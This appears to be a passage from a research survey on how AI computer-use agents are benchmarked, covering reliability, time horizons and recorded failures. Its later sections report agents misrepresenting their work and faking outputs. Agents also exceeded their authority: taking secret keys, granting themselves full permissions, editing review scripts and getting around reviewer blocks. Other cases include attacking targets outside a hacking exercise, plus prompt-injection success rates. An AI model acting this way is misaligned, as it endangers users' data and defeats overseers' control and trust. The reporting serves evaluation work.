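Readers often cannot find out which test conditions applied. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and none disclosed the cost of running the models. One person did the scoring, so the average is approximate.

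### Training on the test

A model can also score well because the tasks or their answers were in its training data, or because the agent found them on the web during the test. This problem is called contamination. OSWorld's tasks and expected results are public, so an agent could in principle download a task's finished file. Epoch AI rates the benchmark's contamination risk as medium but knows of no agent that has cheated this way.

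Training on close copies of the test's tasks is harder to rule out. Practising on LibreOffice tasks is a legitimate way for a model to learn LibreOffice. But if a developer trains a model on hundreds of variations of the test's own tasks, its score will rise by more than its usefulness in an office. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a high-school student for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

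The clearest case comes from programming. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, partly because of contamination. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* also reports an audit of problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* put the share of broken tasks in the recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, at about 30%.

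Researchers can check for contamination by testing a model on newer material of the same kind. Epoch AI did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game from nearly a decade ago that models know a lot about. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out this year. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the result suggests Astra was not relying on memory alone.

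Keeping tasks private prevents most contamination but makes faults harder to find. Users could report the 300 problems in OSWorld because they could see the tasks. Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* on 8 October 2026, labels the public *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" but gives no verdict on the mostly private Remote Labor Index.

### A test is not a typical workload

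Even a score measured without error is an average over the tasks chosen for the test. Suppose an agent completes 90% of spreadsheet tasks and 40% of email tasks. It would score 65% on a test with equal numbers of each, but only about 53% in an office where three-quarters of the tasks involve email.

Epoch AI considers OSWorld's tasks realistic, though most are small parts of a larger activity. The median task needs six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12% need more than 20. The tasks also run on Linux with mostly free software, whereas most offices use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI doubts that this difference inflates agents' scores, because developers have more reason to train models on the popular programs.

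Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues point out, but much office work is not easy to grade. When a request is vague, an employee could ask what it means, but a test may measure how well the agent guesses. For example, one OSWorld task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to follow.

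### A checklist for new scores

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. Few do so yet. These questions cover the main problems:

1. Which release of the test did the agent take, and did it attempt all the tasks?
2. Does the percentage count finished tasks, partial credit, or comparisons won and tied?
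3. Who or what graded the work? If it was an AI judge, did anyone compare its verdicts with people's, using agents as strong as this one?
4. Which scaffold, effort setting, step limit and budget did the agent have?
5. Is the score an average or the best of several runs?
6. Who ran the test, and has anyone else got a similar result?
7. Could the model have seen the tasks or close copies of them?
8. How closely do the tasks match the work that the agent would actually do?

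## Does success hold up over repeated runs and longer tasks?

An agent that completes a task once often fails at the same task the next time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), an agent running GPT-5 attempted short desktop tasks ten times each. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. Agents also tend to do worse on longer tasks. This pattern is clear in software work but weak or absent in some other kinds of remote work.

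### Measuring repeated success

The usual measure is pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench, because a company needs its customer-service agent to handle a request correctly every time. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

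Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k from all n. The ratio is the chance that k runs picked at random were all successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and on average this shortcut overstates reliability.

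A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

In the same example, pass@2 is 100%, because only one run failed, so any two runs include a success. This measure suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works. It is misleading for a refund, which the agent issues only once, and for any work where nobody can tell the good attempt from the bad ones.

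An average score doesn't show how reliable an agent is. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of success each time it attempts any task, while another always succeeds on 75% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 75%, but the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, averaged across tasks (pass^8), is about 10% (0.75⁸) for the first agent and 75% for the second. After a short trial, an employer could give the second agent only the tasks it can do, but someone would have to check everything the first agent produced.

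### What repeated runs show

When τ-bench came out in 2024, GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the retail cases on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same case in all eight attempts, was below 25%. Yao and colleagues took this as a sign that such agents were fragile. If GPT-4o had had a 61.2% chance on every case, though, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been fairly dependable on some cases.

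Newer agents show the same mixture. The table gives the results of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues for three runs of each OSWorld task. The last column is the average success rate cubed, which is what pass^3 would be if an agent had the same chance of succeeding on every task.

| Agent | Average success | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
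| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |

In the ten-run test, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about 36% of the tasks and failed every time on about 22%. On the remaining 42% or so, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A single successful demonstration is least useful for predicting the next run on these tasks.

An agent can also get the same score in two runs while passing different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of an interface, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in both of its runs, but 17.3% of the tasks, about 48, had a different result the second time. As many tasks changed from pass to fail as from fail to pass, so a stable overall score doesn't show that an agent behaves the same way on each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, argues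 that published scores too often rely on a single run.

There is less evidence on the newest models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) ran 13 agents three times on multi-stage data analysis and required every decision to be correct. On one group of tasks, 11 of the agents had a pass^3 of zero, meaning that they passed no task in all three runs, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached only 11.1%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means that it either passed a task in all three runs or failed it in all three.

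### Is reliability improving?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. They ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks were the 26 sound airline cases from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

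This conclusion depends partly on the definition of reliability, which was meant to be separate from accuracy. The consistency score for a task is (2 × success rate − 1)², so a task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it in half the runs. If a better model sometimes passes tasks that its predecessor always failed, its consistency can fall even though it has become more useful. pass^k can therefore rise while this measure improves slowly.

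Their overall score also covers robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Most models handled simulated tool failures, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording of a request. Recent models had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. A supervisor would need agents to do this in order to check only the doubtful answers.

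### Why the same task can end differently

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, which can make its results vary between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller models. Pass^3 rose by about five points for two of them and fell by about six for the third. All three still passed some tasks in one run and failed them in another.

Rewriting the tasks to spell out what the grading program required helped more, raising pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Sonnet 4.6. When an instruction has several reasonable readings, an agent may choose a different one each time. Some of the improvement comes from fixing vague wording in OSWorld's tasks, but requests from colleagues can also be vague.

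The researchers then gave each agent a plan drawn from its earlier attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen further, to 65.1%, while Sonnet 4.6's had fallen to 66.2%. Writing the plans required knowing which earlier attempts had succeeded, which office staff often would not know. Even cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 on the original instructions from 61.2% to 55.7%.

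### How small errors add up

An agent has more chances to make a mistake on a longer task. In the simplest model, a task is a chain of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If errors are independent and the agent can never undo one, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. The table uses 30 and 318 steps, roughly the averages given earlier for the first OSWorld and for OSWorld 2.0.

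| Success per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right would look competent and usually finish short tasks, but it would almost never finish the long ones. Under this model, a small improvement can also seem sudden. Reducing errors from 1% of steps to 0.1% is hard to notice on a 30-step task, which the agent could usually finish already, but it turns most 318-step tasks from failures into successes.

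Both assumptions are wrong in practice. An agent can recover from many errors, for example by noticing that a form did not save and saving it again. If it made errors in 1% of steps but repaired nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps would do lasting damage, and it would complete 73% of the 318-step tasks instead of 4%. But agents seem to do little of this repair. XLANG Lab found that the models it studied on OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

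Errors are also correlated. An agent that misunderstands an old expenses portal will probably misuse it on every screen, while one that understands it may make no mistakes there. Suppose an agent never errs on half of a set of 318-step tasks and errs in 2% of steps on the other half. Its average success per step is 99%, so the simple model predicts that it will complete 4% of the tasks, but it would complete about half. The repeated runs on OSWorld support this. If GPT-5 had a 57.6% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all ten runs on about 0.4% of tasks, but it did so on 36%.

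Some steps also matter more than others. Waiting for a page to load, for example, rarely makes a task fail. The model is best used to see how sensitive long tasks are to error rates, while forecasting requires measurements of real tasks.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, instead of counting the agent's steps. Its time horizon is the length of task at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

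1. Experts attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter.

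A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

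Horizons have grown quickly, and the tests have too few long tasks to measure them well. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of the 228 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

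On 20 November, METR published a new round of measurements that added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate fits the earlier estimate, since two doublings would raise the length from 12 hours in February to about 48 hours in September.

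The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handles human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

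In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people took. Extending the time horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it tenfold again to five hours.

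### From software to computer use

METR's main tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people who set the times were new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee. METR reports that agents do worse when tasks are messier and when someone judges the work as a whole.

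Its 2025 comparison across fields found similar exponential growth elsewhere, but from very different starting points. The OSWorld results reported earlier give a rough idea of how far computer use was behind software. GPT-5 completed 57.6% of the tasks, half of which take a person about two minutes or less. If task length determined its success, its horizon on desktop work would have been a few minutes, compared with more than two hours in software.

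The gap between computer use and software work probably remains large. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes about 1.6 hours, so its 50% horizon under strict scoring may be around an hour. For the best models on software tasks, the horizon is about a week. The two figures come from different models and scoring rules, but the software figure clearly does not describe what an agent can do in an expenses portal.

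The November measurements also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Does success always fall with length?

Success on OSWorld 2.0 fell sharply as tasks got longer. XLANG Lab had two annotators estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, then divided the tasks into five groups by estimated time. The table shows strict completion for each group.

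| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A single task changes a group's success rate by four to six percentage points, so the small decline over the first three rows could be chance. The drop after that is less likely to be chance, since GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks that take less than 137 minutes but only one of the 38 longer ones.

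The zeros are probably out of date. Fable 5.1 completed about 45 tasks, and only 46 of the tasks take a person less than 90 minutes. Unless it completed nearly all of those 46, it must have completed some longer tasks.

On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, agents did no worse on longer projects, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons describe this work poorly. Current models still can't do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. Other jobs, such as coding or digital art, can take a person hours but a model only minutes.

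The third study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found only a small decline. It drew on more than 10,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. Over 40 language models wrote answers to examples of these tasks. People with experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that the work was barely sufficient but a manager would accept it without edits.

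They fitted the same kind of curve as METR:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(human time)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The estimate of β was −0.31, so if 60% of answers are acceptable for tasks of a certain length, about 52% are acceptable for tasks that take ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", in which AI improves at tasks of all lengths together. They contrast it with METR's steeper curve, which they call a "crashing wave", in which AI improves at tasks of one length after another.

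### Why the studies disagree

Differences in scoring explain some of the disagreement. Under strict completion, longer tasks may have more checkpoints to miss. In the other two studies, people gave one overall rating and may have overlooked errors in long work. But scoring can't explain all of it, because partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 also got worse with length. XLANG Lab averaged each task's partial score over five models and found that 76% of the tasks longer than two hours scored below 30%, compared with 44% of those under half an hour. On the O*NET tasks, the decline with length was slightly smaller, not larger, when Mertens and colleagues raised the standard to count only answers of superior quality.

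The mix of work matters more. METR's tasks are all fairly similar, so length accounts for much of the difference in difficulty. The Remote Labor Index ranges from jewellery design to data analysis, and the differences between its fields can hide any effect of length within them. In about a quarter of the job families in the O*NET results, for example, a tenfold increase in task length reduced success by 6 to 23 points from a 60% starting point. Mertens and colleagues could not detect an effect in the others.

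The studies also selected their tasks differently. For the O*NET study, GPT-4 first screened out tasks on which a language model would save little time, and the models only had to write an answer. A report that takes a person a week can therefore count as a long task without requiring hundreds of dependent actions in real software. The Remote Labor Index has too few successes to reveal a modest decline in success on longer projects. Its median project takes 11.5 hours, longer than anything in OSWorld 2.0, but agents fail most projects of every length, and even Fable 5 completed only 38 successfully.

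The results suggest that the time a task takes a person predicts failure when it reflects how many steps depend on earlier ones. Mertens and colleagues interpret the slope of their curve similarly. In an expense claim, for example, a wrong account code or a missed email can spoil everything that follows. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, a day of unrelated address changes is a series of short tasks. To judge whether an agent can handle that day, an employer should look at its pass^k on a single address change, not at whether it has an eight-hour time horizon.

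## What goes wrong when an agent fails?

Agents usually fail long office tasks because they lose track of a requirement or stop without checking the result, and less often because they have trouble operating the software. Some failures do more harm than an unfinished task, such as publishing a secret key, handing in faked work or doing something nobody authorised. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra did these things much less often than its predecessor. There is less evidence on whether the newest models still lose track of requirements.

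### What the recorded attempts show

The most detailed evidence comes from the recorded attempts behind the OSWorld 2.0 results of June 2026. XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label the problems in each attempt, using the instruction, the agent's actions and the scoring feedback. People checked the labels. The table uses figures from *OSWORLD 2.0* to show the share of each model's 108 attempts that had each problem. One attempt can have several problems.

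| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible result with something wrong or missing | 85% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Stopped too early or without enough checking | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Repeated retries without making progress | 56% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| Drifted from the instruction or lost a requirement | 48% | 54% | 42% | 81% |
| Misread the screen or could not use it reliably | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
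| Ran out of steps or time | 1% | 24% | 12% | 31% |

The top row describes how attempts ended more than why they failed. GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks, so the 92 attempts with this problem include nearly all its failures. It ran out of steps or time only once, which fits the earlier finding that raising its step limit did not help.

The labels are rough, and GPT-5.5 labelled its own attempts as well as its competitors'. XLANG Lab flagged a possible fault in the test environment or the scoring in 31% to 43% of attempts, so the agent may not have caused every failure.

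### Lost requirements, late messages and guesses

In one task, the agent fills in purchase orders for an accountant, following rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent works, a new message allows an exception for one camera. A later message raises the limit on hardware purchases from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will follow outdated rules. Opus 4.7 missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the workbook instead of adding the approved purchases.

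Agents also forget things they have read. XLANG Lab says this happens because they often keep requirements and evidence only in their running reasoning, or a compressed version of it, and lose details over hundreds of steps. In one attempt at the expense claim described earlier, the agent took 493 steps, checked the receipts against the bank charges and submitted the report. It earned 76% of the credit because it got the location for a daily allowance wrong and left out some supporting images.

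When information is missing altogether, the agent should ask for it. In one task, a student applying for a visa has a bank certificate showing $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the simulated user for a new certificate and finished the application. Weaker models submitted the application without evidence of sufficient funds. Too few tasks test this skill to measure how often agents guess instead of asking.

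### Stopping without checking

Checking made up about 10% of the models' activity, and recovery and repair made up even less. Opus 4.7, for example, spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Most attempts included some fruitless retrying, but it rarely took more than 2% of a model's effort.

More checking would not be enough by itself, because agents sometimes notice a problem and carry on anyway. In the purchase-order task, once the agent had built an early decision into its plan, it often failed to go back and correct everything that depended on that decision when later evidence went against it.

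### Why hidden information was the hardest problem

A low score on tasks with late messages does not prove that the messages caused the failures. The agent may have failed before any message arrived. XLANG Lab therefore examined the attempts of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3, and gave each attempt one of three labels for every difficulty its task contained:

- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it.
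- **Blocked:** the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason, or took a shortcut around it.

A shortcut can produce a misleading score. One task uses a browser game to test whether an agent can react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 passed by running a script that read the picture and pressed the keys, so XLANG Lab labelled the attempt Untested. GPT-5.5's partial score on the six tasks with moving screens was 57.8%, its highest for any type of difficulty, but this is weak evidence that the model can follow a moving screen.

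XLANG Lab concluded that all three models were weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state, which means finding facts that the instruction leaves out and keeping them up to date. This includes working out unstated facts, tracking many items at once, choosing between conflicting records, and noticing that the task has changed. In the expense claim, for instance, the agent has to realise that an old report contains the employee number. Such facts are probably easy to miss because the software gives no warning. A form filled in from an outdated message looks the same as a correct one, whereas a wrong click often produces a visible error.

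The raw scores do not show this pattern. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on tasks with unstated facts and 43.9% on tasks that need visual precision. The conclusion therefore depends on XLANG Lab's judgement of why each attempt failed.

### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

XLANG Lab's analysis covers models that were available in June. The evidence on models released since August is much patchier, but some of the same faults clearly remain.

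The best-documented failure is skipping checks. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra reported as a finding that 22% of answers were missing, when its own settings had caused the gap. Agents also still seem to have trouble finding hidden information. Astra failed more than half of the tasks in Zapier's AutomationBench, where much of the difficulty is in finding the current record or the relevant policy, but its score does not measure how many of the failures came from missed information.

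Agents may now handle changing requirements better. OpenAI reports that earlier models sometimes treated a follow-up message as a new goal and forgot the original request, but that Astra can take in new requirements without losing the old ones. OpenAI also says Astra is better at deciding when to ask a question, but its launch post gives no failure rate for either skill.

### Visual errors and moving screens

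Current models rarely have trouble finding a button, but they are worse at judging what a picture or a 3D shape contains. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a user who is afraid of spiders wants them blacked out of a 19-second game video. Opus 4.7 looked at sample frames, estimated where the spiders were and wrote a script to draw black boxes there. At one point the box covered the right side of the picture while the spider was on the left. Elsewhere the boxes were so large they hid much of the background. The video had the correct length and frame rate, and it earned 69% of the credit.

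Agents can also fail because the screen changes between their screenshot and their click. On an imitation travel site, an advertisement drifts across the page, and in one attempt the agent repeatedly clicked where the advertisement's close button had been. XLANG Lab considers this a limit of the screenshot method that more reasoning cannot overcome. The limit is not absolute, though, because Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement in its attempt.

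These difficulties help explain why a task can be easy for people and hard for agents. The models' average partial score was above 70% on only 11% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that would take a skilled person under half an hour.

### Waiting for something to happen

Some work is mostly waiting, such as watching for a job advertisement and applying when it appears. *SENTINELBENCH* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including email, a calendar and a share-trading site. Each task normally lasts up to ten minutes. In 20 of them the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

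GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested, completed 68% of the tasks when it had an ordinary pause command. It often stopped too early. In one task, it was supposed to report when a colleague mentioned the user in a chat, but it stopped after reporting that nobody had yet. It also stopped early in 30% of the tasks where the event it was waiting for never happened.

Maldaner and colleagues then replaced the pause command with a waiting tool. The agent states what it is waiting for, and the tool checks the page about once a second and consults the model only when something new appears. GPT-5.4's success rate rose to 75%, and the advantage grew when the tasks lasted up to 40 minutes:

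| GPT-5.4 on tasks of up to 40 minutes | Pause command | Waiting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

The pause command costs more because the agent repeatedly wakes up, takes a screenshot and goes back to sleep. The waiting tool did not help on ten-minute tasks where the agent had to act, for example by opening each chat to look for an attachment. GPT-5.4 completed 50% of these tasks with the tool and 60% without it. The tool may be less useful when the information is on a page that isn't open. GPT-5.4 is now several generations old and ran with low reasoning effort, so newer models may be better at waiting.

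### Work that is not what it seems

GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make its picture of the redesigned bathroom, and the Center for AI Safety describes the picture as faked. An architect normally produces such a picture from the 3D model, so it shows the design the client will get. A client who approved GPT-5.5's picture would be approving a room the agent had not designed. This single case doesn't show how often agents do this or whether GPT-5.5 meant to mislead anyone.

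False reports of success are easier to count. In the Zapier analysis mentioned earlier, two models claimed success in most of the tasks they failed. On OSWorld 2.0, agents stopped too early or without enough checking in 75% to 83% of attempts, but this doesn't measure false reports, because an agent can stop early and report that it did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks chosen to provoke false statements. In programming tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run a check it had not run. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. On a test of misleading claims about their own abilities, the rates were 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions its products normally include to discourage this behaviour,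 so users should see lower rates.

### Damage along the way

An agent can complete a task and still do harm. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. XLANG Lab had planted a fake secret access key in one of the files. The model read the file, treated the key as an ordinary part of the program and uploaded it with everything else. It received full marks for the task, and only a separate safety check found the leak. In another task, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free disk space and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which left no free space.

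XLANG Lab also counted how often GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used methods it considered unsafe. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of its 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45, mostly by changing system settings. They also read hidden application data in 16 and 14 tasks, respectively. These methods can cause damage. While making a slide presentation, GPT-5.5 repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close. When the program offered to recover the open document, the agent discarded the recovery data and confirmed the choice. On a real user's computer, this could have destroyed unsaved work.

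OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its employees to estimate how Astra would behave in real use, with another model simulating the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's as serious, meaning a reasonable user would strongly object. In one of Astra's, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking. Less serious flags fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but flags for searching for passwords and keys became more common.

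Serious flags were rare, occurring in 0.06% of Astra's tasks, but at that rate an employer that gave agents a million such tasks would expect about 600. Programming inside OpenAI also differs from ordinary office work.

### Going beyond the task

The best-documented real incidents come from security testing, not offices. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI models misbehaved seriously in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI, difficult problems from a hacking benchmark were central to the incident. The company then built a test that gives an agent very hard or impossible hacking problems and the chance to cheat by attacking a system outside its assignment. GPT-6 Astra never cheated this way. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, did so in 48% of cases according to the launch post, and in 55.4% at maximum reasoning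 effort according to the system card.

The result is good evidence of improvement on that test but does not show that Astra always stays within its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in a different simulated hacking exercise, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded internet access more clearly. No real system was at risk, and Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it could behave differently on a real network.

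Two other OpenAI tests are closer to office work. One starts just after an automatic reviewer has blocked one of the agent's actions. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar action, and Astra in none. The other test uses ordinary obstacles, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, but an agent that tries to get around access restrictions could open files that the company meant to keep private.

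Progress between models has been uneven. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks, though still at a low rate. In late September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

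### Hostile instructions

An agent reads web pages and emails written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to redirect it, for example to send out private data. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol.

Attackers can try more than once, however. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used 1,810 attacks on programming, tool use and computer use to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. The chance was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on. These were selected attacks, so the figures do not apply to an ordinary inbox, but they suggest that an agent with access to valuable data still needs other protection.

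### What reduces these failures

One remedy is to make the agent ask before certain actions, such as buying something or sending some kinds of message. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The table shows how often the agent caused an unintended outcome, with and without a written policy on when to ask.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra with policy |
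|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate, but Astra still did better without the policy than Sol did with it. For Astra, the policy mainly reduced unauthorised transactions and made no clear difference to data leaks. An agent asks for approval only if it recognises that an action needs approval. Sonnet 4.6 saw nothing unusual in the file with the access key, so a rule to ask before sharing secrets might not have helped.

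An independent check can catch mistakes that the agent doesn't notice. OpenAI's automatic reviewer greatly reduced Sol's failure rate on a computer-use safety test and lowered Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. Without a reviewer, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 9.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 failed 11.5%, though OpenAI, a competitor, designed and ran the test.

A reviewer of this kind looks for dangerous actions and may miss a wrong figure in an expense claim. A person or another system has to compare the finished work with the request to catch such an error. The Center for AI Safety found that a second agent acting as a critic improved freelance projects, but did not measure by how much.

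Restricting permissions protects against mistakes that neither the agent nor a reviewer notices, because an agent cannot leak a key it cannot read or spend money from an account it cannot open. OpenAI's tests do not measure how much harm this prevents, but its replayed tasks show how a restriction can fail. When a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, Astra gave the helper every available permission in the chat, code and task systems and turned off the requirement to approve each action. In another case, Astra edited a script that allowed only reviewed code to go live, so that it could release an unreviewed version. Administrators therefore need to keep such restrictions where the agent cannot change them.

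## When is an agent cheaper or faster than a person?

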